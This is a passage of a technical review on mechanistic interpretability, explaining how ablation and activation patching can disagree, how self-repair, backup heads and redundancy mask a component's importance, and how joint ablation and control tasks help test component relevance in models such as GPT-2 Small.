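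They also describe counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too strong for a network, since a researcher can rerun the same prompt with a different value in the head. The word "the" in "this circuit is the mediator" is harder to justify, because it implies that no other circuit would have passed the same test, and one ablation can't show that.

Joshi and colleagues use the term equivalence class for the explanations that a given set of experiments can't tell apart. They compare it to two iron filings that look and weigh the same, only one of which is magnetised, so that finding the difference takes a magnet. In a network, the test that separates two explanations might be a different replacement value, a different set of prompts, or an intervention in the opposite direction.

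### Necessity and sufficiency

A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails when a researcher removes only that component. It is sufficient if restoring it brings the behaviour back while the rest stays corrupted. Many papers call these experiments noising and denoising, respectively. Heimersheim and Nanda use two toy networks to show that neither property implies the other.

In both networks, components A and B feed an output. Each carries the right signal (1) in the clean run and the wrong one (0) in the corrupted run, and an output of 1 means that the behaviour is present. In the OR network, either component is enough:

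| Run | A | B | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean, A removed | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean, B removed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, A restored | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted, B restored | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the AND network, the output needs both:

| Run | A | B | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean, A removed | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean, B removed | 1 | 0 | 0 |
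| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, A restored | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, B restored | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A researcher who only removes components, one at a time, will find no effect in the OR network, although restoring either one fully recovers the behaviour. In the AND network, removing either component destroys the behaviour, but a researcher who only restores them one at a time will find no effect. Real results usually fall in between, which is one reason to state necessity and sufficiency as probabilities.

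*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) extends this to circuits built from AND gates, OR gates and adders, which sum their inputs. Corrupting components finds all the inputs of AND gates but misses inputs of OR gates, while restoring them does the reverse. Both methods find all the inputs of adders. The paper also proves that the smallest set of connections that best reproduces the behaviour contains only one input from each OR gate, which can be any of them. Two researchers could therefore publish different circuits for the same network that both get the best possible score.

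Restoring a late component can be sufficient to restore performance even if earlier components did most of the computation, because the late component's clean value already includes their results. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". When the corrupted prompts are random words, corrupting either the head or the neuron breaks the completion. Restoring the neuron alone repairs it, but restoring the head alone doesn't, because "Peace" is still missing.

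### How far the two experiments disagree

The gap between the two experiments has an exact size. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the drop from corrupting a component equals the gain from restoring it plus an interaction term:

$$\text{interaction} = s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{ablated}} - s_{\text{restored}} + s_{\text{corrupted}}$$

Here $s_{\text{ablated}}$ is the score of the clean run with the component's corrupted value written in. The interaction for either component is $1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$ in the OR network and $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = +1$ in the AND network. If the ablation of the head in the worked example used the corrupted value, the head's interaction is $3 - 2.4 - 0 + (-3) = -2.4$, so it behaves more like an input to an OR gate.

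In GPT-2 Small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured a negative interaction for one of the name movers, the heads that copy the right name to the output, and a positive interaction for one of the heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name. Restoration alone had almost no effect for the heads that detect the repeated name, because their influence depends on other heads being active at the same time, so a researcher who only restored heads would miss part of the published circuit.

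How much the two experiments disagree also depends on the prompts. When the corrupted prompt only swapped the two names, the experiments ranked the heads of GPT-2 Small in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92). When it used unrelated names, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 Small and 0.15 in GPT-2 Medium. A list of the most important heads in GPT-2 Medium therefore depends heavily on which experiment produced it.

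Vaidyanathan and colleagues also prove that the size of the interaction is at most the product of three quantities: how far the change of prompt moves the component, how far it moves everything that bypasses the component, and how sharply the later computation curves. The interaction is zero if the later computation is linear. If the clean and corrupted prompts are close, the first two quantities are small. This explains why the direct and indirect effects nearly summed to the total effect in the gender-bias study by Vig and colleagues, who changed a single word of the prompt.

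Transformers compiled from known programs are a poor guide to how components interact in trained models. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction for any component in 99 of 129 compiled programs, so a method that works well on compiled models may do worse on trained ones.

Components also interact when a researcher removes several at once, so the effect of removing a group is not the sum of its members' separate effects. Removing all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small lowered the average logit difference by 3.68, less than removing only the 26 heads of the published circuit did. Some of the other 118 heads must therefore lower the logit difference, at least once the circuit is removed. Shapley values are one way to divide a group's effect among its members.

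### A theorem on patching and ablation

In the toy networks, corrupting and restoring disagree because A and B interact. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, shows that patching and ablation can disagree even when the components' contributions simply add up. Suppose that a network makes a yes-or-no decision according to the sign of a score:

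$$s(x) = s_0(x) + \sum_i \beta_i\,\alpha_i(x)$$

The number $\alpha_i(x)$ is the value of component $i$ on input $x$, $\beta_i$ is its weight in the decision, and $s_0(x)$ collects everything else. Take an input $x_B$ with a negative score and a matched input $x_A$ with a positive one. The theorem gives the change in the score of $x_B$ under each intervention:

- Patching component $i$ from $x_A$ changes the score by $\beta_i\,[\alpha_i(x_A) - \alpha_i(x_B)]$.
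- Ablating component $i$, which here means deleting its contribution, changes the score by $-\beta_i\,\alpha_i(x_B)$.

The effect of patching a component depends on the difference between its values on the two inputs, while the effect of ablating it depends on its value on the input under test. Either quantity can be large when the other is small. For example, a component with the value 5 on both inputs has no effect when patched but may have a large one when ablated.

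Khemais then builds a case in which patching any one component flips the decision but ablating any one does not. The construction works for two or more components. With three, each component has weight 1 and a value of −0.5 on $x_B$ and 1 on $x_A$. $s_0$ is 0.5 on both inputs, so the score of $x_A$ is 3.5.

| Run on $x_B$ | Values of the three components | Score | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
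| Unchanged | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | −1 | no |
| One component patched from $x_A$ | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| One component ablated | 0, −0.5, −0.5 | −0.5 | no |
| All three ablated | 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 | yes |

Khemais attributes the disagreement to redundancy, since any one of the components can flip the decision when patched. But patching and ablation can also disagree when there is only one component. If $s_0$ is −0.5 and the single component has the values above, the score is −1 on $x_B$ and 0.5 on $x_A$. The component carries the entire difference between the inputs. On $x_B$, patching in its value from $x_A$ flips the decision, but ablating it doesn't, because zero is only a third of the way from −0.5 to 1. A successful patch and a failed ablation are therefore weak evidence of redundancy until the researcher has compared the sizes of the two changes.

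The theorem assumes an idealised network in which the components' contributions add up, the decision is a linear function of their sum, and deleting one component leaves the others unchanged. The last assumption generally fails in a transformer, because ablating a head also changes the input to the MLP in the same layer. Khemais derives a formula for the resulting error and measures its size for 39 ablations in five small trained transformers. The larger the error, the less often the idealised model predicted the network's answer (a rank correlation of −0.83). Unlike most language models, the test networks had no rescaling step before the output, so their readout was exactly linear.

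Patching and ablation can disagree about the same component in a trained network. Khemais trained small transformers to look up a value in a short list of key–value pairs. The query shows either the key itself or a disguised key that the network must first decode. In one network, patching the output of the first-layer MLP flipped the answer in 85% of the test pairs. Removing the corresponding directions from the MLP's weights still left 57% of the answers correct. A researcher might call this MLP essential based on the patching result alone, or a partial contributor based on the ablation alone.

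### Causes that single interventions miss

Most ablations rely on the counterfactual reasoning that a component didn't cause a behaviour if the behaviour would have happened without it. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, takes examples from philosophy in which this reasoning fails.

Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so by the counterfactual test neither throw caused it to break, even though together they did. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and the OR network is an example. It can also occur without exact logic gates. If two neurons both excite a third, and either one can bring it close to its maximum, removing one barely changes the third's activity.

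Preemption is a related case. Suzy's rock breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Similarly, a backup component in a network may take over only after another component is ablated, which is a form of self-repair. Mueller considers preemption easier to detect than overdetermination, because a researcher who has found one component can ablate it and search again. With overdetermination, the researcher has no such starting point, and testing every combination of components is impossible in practice.

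Counterfactual dependence is also not always transitive. If a boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker may duck because of it and survive because of ducking. But the hiker's survival doesn't depend on the boulder, since without it there would have been no danger. Similarly, removing one component can leave the output unchanged even if that component strongly affects a second, which strongly affects the output.

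Mueller found an example in how Pythia 70M, a very small language model, continues numbered lists. Other researchers had traced the features that affect the model's answer and found one, in the fourth layer, that promotes the next item in a sequence. No earlier features appeared to feed into it. When Mueller used that feature's activity as the score, instead of the model's answer, the traced inputs included features for particular numbers, then for lists of numbers, then for increasing sequences. The components that build an intermediate result may show up only when the researcher measures that result.

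To miss fewer causes, Mueller advises researchers to remove components where they are active and inject strong activations where they are inactive. A component counts as a cause if removing it harms the behaviour or injecting it produces the behaviour. This test identifies the inputs of both toy networks as causes, although in the AND network only removal identifies them.

Mueller acknowledged that, as of 2024, nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components cause the same effect, their contributions often add up, so removing any one still makes a measurable difference. Vaidyanathan and colleagues have since measured negative interactions, which show that some heads can partly stand in for others. But these measurements don't distinguish heads that contribute at the same time from backups that respond to the ablation.

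### When a drop overstates relevance

A drop in performance can make a component look more relevant to a task than it is, because the intervention may have damaged the network in general. If later layers need some steady input to work properly, removing the source of that input lowers the score on almost any task, including the one under study.

In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) try to separate the two kinds of effect by replacing a component's output first with its output on a matched prompt and then with zeros. For each replacement, they divide the average squared change in the score by twice the score's variance. If the wrong content from the matched prompt does more harm than zeros, they conclude that the component carries information for the task. If the zeros do more harm, later layers depend more on the component's presence than on its particular content.

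Their clearest result is for the first-layer MLP of GPT-2 Small, at the last token of prompts about facts. Swapping in its output from another prompt did 2.3 times as much harm as zeroing its output. For the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", swapping in the output from "Cologne Carnival can be found in" moved the right answer from first place to 95th. Three standard importance measures, including zero ablation, ranked this MLP only 9th to 13th among 24 groups of components. In the late MLPs, the two interventions did about the same harm, or zeroing did more.

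Guo and colleagues also varied the matched prompts to find out what information the MLP carries. The swap index fell from 0.214 to 0.081 when the second prompt asked for the same relation (such as citizenship) about a different subject, but only to 0.172 when it asked for a different relation about the same subject. They infer that the MLP carries information about the kind of question. A simpler explanation may be enough, which is that the MLP carries information about the token at its own position. A first-layer MLP works largely from that token, and in the Yahoo example the swap replaces the result for "by" with the result for "in". Under either explanation the effect comes from content and not from general damage, but the simpler one would make the MLP less interesting.

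Performance can also drop because the ablation disrupts components further downstream, even if the ablated component contributes nothing specific to the behaviour. For example, adult zebra finches need a brain area called HVC to sing their learned courtship song, and a neighbouring area, Nif, sends HVC excitatory input. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) silenced Nif with a drug in five birds. The birds usually sang within 20 minutes, but their songs had degenerated into variable, unstructured sounds, much like those of adult birds without HVC.

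In another five birds, the researchers destroyed Nif permanently. These birds first sang again two days later, and their songs were close to their original ones. They hadn't practised in the meantime, so relearning can't explain the recovery.

To find out what had happened in those two days, Otchy and colleagues recorded from HVC while they destroyed Nif on one side of the brain. Spontaneous activity in HVC immediately dropped sharply, then recovered over the following hours. The song and the pattern of HVC activity during singing had returned to their earlier form by about the second day. The sudden loss of input had disrupted HVC, which then adjusted to working without it.

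Rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, showed the same discrepancy. Temporarily silencing their motor cortex ruined the skill, although rats keep it after permanent damage to the same area. One rat underwent both procedures, and its performance was intact ten days after the permanent damage.

A scientist who ran only the silencing experiment would probably have concluded that the song depends on Nif. That is true for the minutes after silencing, but it doesn't explain well where the bird stores its song. Hu and colleagues apply the comparison to neural networks, where the effect of ablating a component also depends on both the component and how everything downstream responds.

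The problem is worse for networks than for birds, because a bird's brain can adjust within days but a trained network's weights stay fixed. Every ablation therefore resembles the sudden silencing. The nearest equivalent of a permanent lesion would be to train the network further without the component, but the network might then learn a new way to do the task, which the birds could not do without practice.

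Removing more of the network can sometimes test whether a component is necessary. In one of the small lookup networks, Khemais removed the relevant directions from the weights of a single head. The network then wrongly decoded the key on 93% of format A queries, while it still answered 96% of format B queries correctly. When Khemais extended the same treatment to the MLP in that layer, the network answered 99.7% of format A queries correctly and failed on nearly all of format B. The network could therefore handle format A without the head, and the earlier errors had depended on what the MLP contributed in the head's absence.

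### Showing that the damage is specific

To check whether an ablation causes general damage, researchers usually run the same ablation on other tasks. If the component matters specifically for the target task, the ablation should lower performance on that task more than on tasks with similar inputs and difficulty.

Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, used this control on five Qwen and Gemma models. Each prompt contains a short record with a website's domain name and IP address, and the model has to copy out one of them. The researchers zeroed one head at a time and measured the drop $\Delta$ in the log-probability of the first token of the right answer. They measured the same drop on three control tasks:

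- **Category:** the same record, with a question about the type of website.
- **Vocabulary:** the same record, with a question about what "IP" stands for.
- **Arithmetic:** a simple sum, with no record.

A head passes if its selectivity is positive:

$$\text{selectivity} = \Delta_{\text{retrieval}} - \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\Delta_{\text{category}} + \Delta_{\text{vocabulary}} + \Delta_{\text{arithmetic}}\right)$$

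This rules out the possibility that removing the head hurts every task equally. The category task is the most useful of the three because it keeps the whole record and changes only the question. Arithmetic is a weaker match because, with it as the comparison, a head that only helps the model read any record would still look specific to the original task.

Averaging the controls can also hide a large drop on one of them. Suppose that removing a head lowers performance by 0.5 on retrieval, 0.9 on category, 0.1 on vocabulary and 0.2 on arithmetic. The average control drop is 0.4, so the head passes with a selectivity of 0.1, even though removing it hurts the category task most. A stricter test would be to require that the retrieval drop exceed every control drop by more than the measurement noise, and to report all four drops.

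Kadir and colleagues kept up to 20 selective heads per model, then filtered these down to between one and nine. They patched each final set as a group, at the last token only. To test sufficiency, they copied the heads' outputs from a retrieval prompt into the matching category prompt and measured the rise in the log-probability of the address or domain name. To test necessity, they copied in the opposite direction and measured the drop. They compared the results with those from random sets of heads of the same size.

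| Model | Rise, selected heads | Rise, random heads | Drop, selected heads | Drop, random heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 9.35 | −1.03 | 0.103 | −0.003 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.22 | 0.06 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.04 | 0.21 | 0.020 | 0.001 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 3.33 | −0.45 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.18 | −0.17 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

In Qwen3.5-4B, the selected heads made the right answer about 11,000 times as probable in a prompt that didn't ask for it. Corrupting the same heads lowered the right answer's probability by only a tenth. This looks like the OR network, with other heads able to do the same job.

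But the choice of score may explain much of the gap. Kadir and colleagues point out that in two of the models the clean log-probability is about −0.0001, a probability of 99.99% for the right answer. If an ablation made the odds of the right answer seven times worse, the log-probability would fall by only about 0.0006, which would appear in the table as 0.001. The logit difference would fall by about 2. The table is therefore good evidence that these heads can supply the answer, but weak evidence about whether the models depend on them.

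The study also tested whether the original set of 20 heads was unique. A second search removed heads cumulatively, at each step choosing the head whose removal did the most further damage. In every model, it found a set whose removal did as much damage as removing the original 20, but the two sets had only three to five heads in common. So even with the specificity control, the results don't justify calling the original 20 *the* heads that retrieve the address.

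## What follows when performance barely changes

Suppose that ablating the head in the worked example had lowered the logit difference from 3 to 2.95 instead of 2.4. A researcher might conclude that the model doesn't use this head to choose the name. That may be right, but four other explanations fit the result equally well:

| Explanation | Why the drop is small | Evidence that would favour it |
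| --- | --- | --- |
| Irrelevance | The head contributes nothing to the behaviour | The drop stays near zero with other replacement values, scores and prompts, and after the removal of possible stand-ins |
| Redundancy | Other components supply the same information, and the output needs only some of them | Removing them together costs more than the separate drops add up to, but their own outputs don't change when the head goes |
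| Self-repair | Later components change their contributions after the ablation | Holding those components at their original outputs makes the drop larger |
| Signal left in | The replacement value still carries the information | A classifier can still read the information after the ablation, or another replacement gives a larger drop |
| Insensitive score or inputs | The effect falls on something the score doesn't capture, or on prompts outside the set | A finer score or different prompts show a drop |

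Several of these can hold at once. The last two are usually the cheapest to check.

### Scores and inputs that miss the effect

Early evidence came from image classifiers. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), a review, reports little relation between how selective a unit is for one class of image and how much accuracy the network loses without it. It had been natural to expect the most selective units to matter most, because neuroscientists had long concentrated on neurons that respond clearly to one thing.

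The choice of score partly explains why performance barely changes. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed single units from a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Removing one unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% on youth hostels and by 15% on bedrooms. A loss of 23 points on one class in 365 lowers the average by only 0.06 points. For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10%.

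With 200 test images per class, the largest of 365 per-class drops will look sizeable partly by chance. But chance doesn't explain why the damaged classes were the ones you would expect from the unit's preferred images. Selective units also tended to cause larger drops on their worst-hit class, even though they did less damage overall. The 2018 review describes the link between selectivity and the largest drop as fairly weak, with a correlation of about 0.22.

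*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that an average can also hide a loss when accuracy on other classes rises after the ablation and cancels it. The paper also cites mixed results for language models. Removing units selective for linguistic features did more harm than removing other units, but removing a well-known "sentiment neuron" had equivocal effects.

When ablating selective units barely changes performance, the score is not always the reason. *Much Easier Said Than Done* (2022) ablated groups of units in four image classifiers and found that removing highly selective units caused only small deficits, and only in some cases. Selectivity combined with a unit's average activity predicted the damage better than selectivity alone. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, similarly describes some attention heads with readable patterns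 that were dispensable and some with obscure patterns that were critical. Readability is therefore a reasonable basis for choosing which components to test, but weak evidence that the model relies on them.

Scores with a threshold cause the same problem. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studies models given an image that contradicts their background knowledge, and ablates the heads that favour the background answer. In Qwen-VL 7B, 85.5% of the answers that flipped when all 21 of these heads were ablated didn't flip when any one of them was ablated alone. Counting only flips would therefore give mostly null results for single heads, even though removing one head still lowered the logit margin of the background answer by 0.2 to 1.7. In PaliGemma 3B, the share of flips that no single head produced was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

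The choice of inputs can also hide an effect completely. For example, the head that carries the position of the repeated name had a recovery of exactly 0 when the corrupted prompt kept that position the same.

### Checking that the ablation worked

If the replacement still contains the signal, a null result doesn't show whether the model uses it. Wang and colleagues avoided one version of this problem in the name-completion task. Every prompt in the task repeats a name, so a head's average output over these prompts still indicates that some name is repeated, which helps with the task. They therefore averaged over sentences with three different names, which kept the grammar but removed the repetition.

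*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a study of classifiers that read truth from a model's activations, found no effect on behaviour from removing up to eight directions. But a classifier could still read the signal at layer 24 with a score of 0.997, where guessing would score between 0.5 and 0.6. Removing eight directions left more of the signal readable than removing four. The paper calls the result uninterpretable rather than negative, which seems the right standard.

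*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) supports its null result better. The study looks for heads that encode gene regulation in a model of gene activity. It masks the heads, replaces their attention with uniform attention, and separately zeroes whole MLPs. The last two interventions left the prediction score at 0.703 or 0.704. The paper also measures how much each intervention changed the model's internal state, so the null result can't be due to interventions that did nothing.

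The paper attributes the null result to redundancy spread over many components. But if removing three layers' MLPs leaves a score unchanged to the third decimal, the score might depend on other parts of the model. Checks on the internal state don't rule that out, though a larger ablation that lowered the score would.

A claim that a component doesn't matter also needs a margin, because a drop may fail to reach statistical significance only because the sample is small. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* compares the damage from ablating a block of an image classifier with the damage from a random change of the same size. Before the main runs, the researchers decided to treat any difference under 0.10 percentage points as no difference. For the smallest model, the 90% interval for the difference ran from −0.044 to +0.016, inside the margin. A researcher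 could test the claim "this head matters by less than 0.1" in the same way.

### Backup heads in the name-completion circuit

The best-known misleading null result comes from GPT-2 Small. Wang and colleagues noticed that the name-completion circuit had several copies of each kind of head. To check that they hadn't missed any, they ablated all three name movers they had found, and the logit difference fell by only 5%.

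They then repeated path patching on the ablated model to find the heads that now affected the logits directly, and called the eight strongest "backup name movers". In the intact model, four of these behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two copied the repeated name, which is the wrong answer.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how backup heads take over when the name movers are removed. On their prompts, removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backup heads' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To test whether this rise supported the logit difference, they removed the name movers again but held the backup heads at their outputs from the intact run. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. The model's resilience therefore depends partly on a change in the backup heads,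 which is evidence for self-repair and not just redundancy.

Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout was responsible. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which could encourage the network to develop backup components.

### The Hydra effect

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports similar behaviour in Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind language model trained without dropout. Dropout therefore can't be the general explanation, though it may still play a part in GPT-2.

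They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The first was the layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's preferred answer, excluding any effect that passes through later layers. The second was how much that logit changed when they resample-ablated the layer.

Ablating a layer should lower the preferred answer's logit by at least the layer's direct effect, because ablation removes that direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, the logit fell by less. When the researchers ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, for example, attention layer 20 increased its own contribution, which they call the Hydra effect. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of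 the lost logit.

McGrath and colleagues also use two toy models to show that an ablation with no effect can have very different causes. In both, component $x$ copies the input $u$, and the output is $x$ plus the response of a second component:

- **Erasure:** the second component always outputs $-x$. The total is 0, with or without the ablation.
- **Self-repair:** the second component outputs 0 while $x$ works, and $u$ once $x$ is gone. The total is $u$, with or without the ablation.

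Ablating $x$ leaves the output unchanged in both the erasure model and the self-repair model. But in the erasure model $x$ had no net effect on the output even before the ablation, while in the self-repair model $x$ was fully responsible for the output until the experimenter removed it.

### Measuring self-repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended this work from whole layers to single heads and from factual prompts to ordinary text. They define self-repair on one token as

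$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the right token's logit after the ablation, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. A resampled output rarely favours the right token, so the ablation removes nearly all of the direct effect.

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 but removing it lowers performance by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$, so the rest of the network compensated for 60% of the lost direct effect. A researcher who ranked heads by ablation alone would score this head at 0.2. The formula is less useful for heads that act through later heads, such as those that detect the repeated name, because they have little direct effect to compare with the drop.

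Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair for every head in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training text, then looked at other models. They found it in many later-layer heads across model sizes and families. It was usually incomplete, and it varied so much between tokens that no single percentage can correct an ablation result for it. The same head could have almost no repair on one token and more than full repair on another, where ablating it improved the prediction.

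Part of the repair comes from the rescaling step before the output, which divides the residual stream by its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the remaining contributions grow. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and rescaling then multiplies everything by 1.02. The logit becomes $9.5 \times 1.02 = 9.69$, a drop of 0.31 instead of 0.5. On average, rescaling offset about 30% of a head's direct effect, a figure Rushing and Nanda treat as a rough guide. Rescaling affects logit differences less, since the same factor adds only 0.05 to a difference of 2.5.

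Zero-ablating one last-layer head, where rescaling is the only possible source of repair, sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been helping. The paper recommends avoiding zero ablation or holding the rescaling factor fixed.

Rushing and Nanda also traced repair to small sets of neurons. Suppose an early component adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, so the net contribution is 0.3. When the researcher removes the early component, the neuron stops subtracting. The logit falls by 0.3, and the formula gives a repair of 0.7, although no component has taken over the removed component's function. They call this anti-erasure. The neurons that produce the repair differ from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens they examined.

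They consider the damage to circuit research limited because a few components have much larger effects than the rest. Partial repair therefore seldom changes which components look important, although it can move borderline ones in or out of a circuit. They add that repair may be complete on some narrow tasks. This exception matters a good deal in practice because circuit studies mostly use narrow tasks, including name completion.

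### Compensation that was there before the ablation

The studies above mostly ablated a component and then looked for what changed. In October 2026, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argued that this order is misleading. On their account, the compensating components already respond to the signal in the intact model, often by opposing it, and the ablation only lifts that opposition.

To test this, they varied the signal gradually on the dose scale, where +1 leaves it intact, 0 removes it and −1 reverses it. They applied each dose $\lambda$ to the one or two neurons that carry most of a model's true/false verdict. They then measured how much a later component contributed to the right verdict, by swapping in its value from the partner prompt and recording the loss. They propose that this contribution follows a straight line:

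$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here *own* is what the component contributes when the verdict neurons carry no signal, and $\gamma$ is how strongly it follows them. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative $\gamma$ a counterweight. For one neuron in Mistral-7B, *own* is about −0.39 and $\gamma$ about −0.40. Its contribution is therefore −0.79 in the intact model, −0.39 when the signal is ablated, and about 0 when the signal is reversed. The neuron pushes against the right verdict both with and without the signal, but by 0.40 less without it. Someone who compared only the intact and ablated runs might mistake this improvement for a backup switching on.

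The experiments used instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The researchers chose the components because their weights promote or suppress words about truth, so the 52 can't be used to estimate how common negative slopes are among components in general.

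A non-zero slope also doesn't show that the response is a straight line. To test that, the researchers fitted lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then ran new experiments at +½ and −½. The lines missed the new results by a median of 9% of each component's range, and explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. But the new doses lie between the fitted ones, so many smooth curves would pass the same test, and a quadratic had only about a sixth of the line's squared error. The evidence supports a smooth, nearly straight response for doses between −1 and +1, and counts against the idea that a component has no effect until the dose reaches some threshold.

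The second test used the published name-completion circuit in GPT-2 Small. Ahmad and colleagues dosed two name movers and measured the ten circuit heads in later layers. Seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. The steepest slope, −0.89, belonged to a head that earlier researchers had identified as suppressing the predicted name, and the next steepest was −0.13. Two heads showed no measurable response. The remaining head had a curved response, which became nearly straight when the researchers also controlled the strong suppressor.

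Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that one main task and ten heads in GPT-2 Small can't show how far the law extends. The GPT-2 result also depends on including the undisturbed run in the fit. When they left it out, the results for two of the later heads were no longer significant, while the result for a head that the intervention cannot reach became significant.

"Counterweight" is also a slightly misleading name, because a component with a negative slope doesn't always oppose the answer in the intact model. The backup heads that Gong and colleagues measured already contributed +0.57 towards the right name before any ablation, so as a group they were active and supporting the answer, and they contributed more afterwards. They also responded more strongly as more name movers were removed, which fits a graded response better than a switch.

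The meaning of a small drop depends on when other components compensate for the head. If the head contributes 1.0 and another component always cancels 0.6 of it, an ablation drop of 0.4 is a fair measure of the head's net effect in the intact model. If a backup takes over only after the ablation, the same drop understates what the head was doing. The head contributes in both cases. Measuring the suspected compensators in the unmodified run, and then at several strengths of the intervention, can help separate the two.

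### Ablating components together

Joint ablation, which removes a component along with its possible stand-ins, is the practical test for a suspicious null result. If there is redundancy or self-repair, removing them together should reduce performance by more than the sum of the separate drops. Gong and colleagues found that removing the name movers and the backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small did well when they removed any single MLP after the first layer, but couldn't do the task when they removed all of them. In the MambaVision classifiers, removing every block of one type reduced performance by 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the drops from removing each block alone.

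A joint drop smaller than the sum of the separate drops means something else, though some papers call that redundancy too. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) ablated all 15 pairs of six heads in a model that classifies sprays of particles from collisions. For one pair, the separate drops summed to 2.24, but the joint drop was 0.73. At least one of the two heads must have caused a drop of more than 1.1 when removed alone, so also removing the other head undid part of that damage. This is closer to the AND network than the OR network, since neither head could replace the other.

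The main obstacle to testing heads in combination is the number of runs required. The 144 heads of GPT-2 Small form $144 \times 143 / 2 = 10{,}296$ pairs. Testing them all on 500 prompts takes over 5 million runs, which is feasible for such a small model. A model with 1,024 heads has 523,776 pairs. Testing pairs may not be enough, because if any one of three heads is enough for the task, removing two of them still changes nothing. GPT-2 Small has 487,344 sets of three heads, and nobody could test all $2^{144}$ possible sets of any size.

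Researchers therefore have to choose what to remove. When many units carry the same feature, *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) recommends removing the feature's direction from the layer's output, which removes it from all the units at once. Wang and colleagues looked for sets of heads whose removal affected the full model and their 26-head circuit differently. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads produced only small differences, but a greedy search, which adds heads to the set one at a time, found a set that produced a difference of 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The published circuit therefore leaves out something that the model can use.

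Gong and colleagues start from a set of heads that already looks important. They measure every other head's effect once with that set present and once with it removed, then rank the heads by how much the effect grows. With the three name movers as the starting set, this takes only 284 runs per prompt. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. They also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in every test that intervenes on one component of the intact model at a time. Their method needs the right starting set, however. Across several other sets of heads, its ranking agreed only weakly with directly measured repair (an average rank correlation of 0.12).

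Another option is to remove the whole circuit and search again. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this in four models for a circuit that distinguishes living from non-living things, and found no strong, compact backup. The second search used the same method, data and score as the first, so it could have missed a backup that depends on different inputs or spreads over many more connections.

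## Stating relevance as a size

Joint ablation can show that several components matter together, but not how much of the damage to assign to each. Several formulas give one number per component, but their results can differ widely. In the worked example, the head's effect is 10% of the gap between the clean and corrupted scores when measured by removal and 50% when measured by restoration. Removal and restoration measure different effects, so neither figure is a poor estimate of a single true relevance.

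### Drops, recoveries and shares

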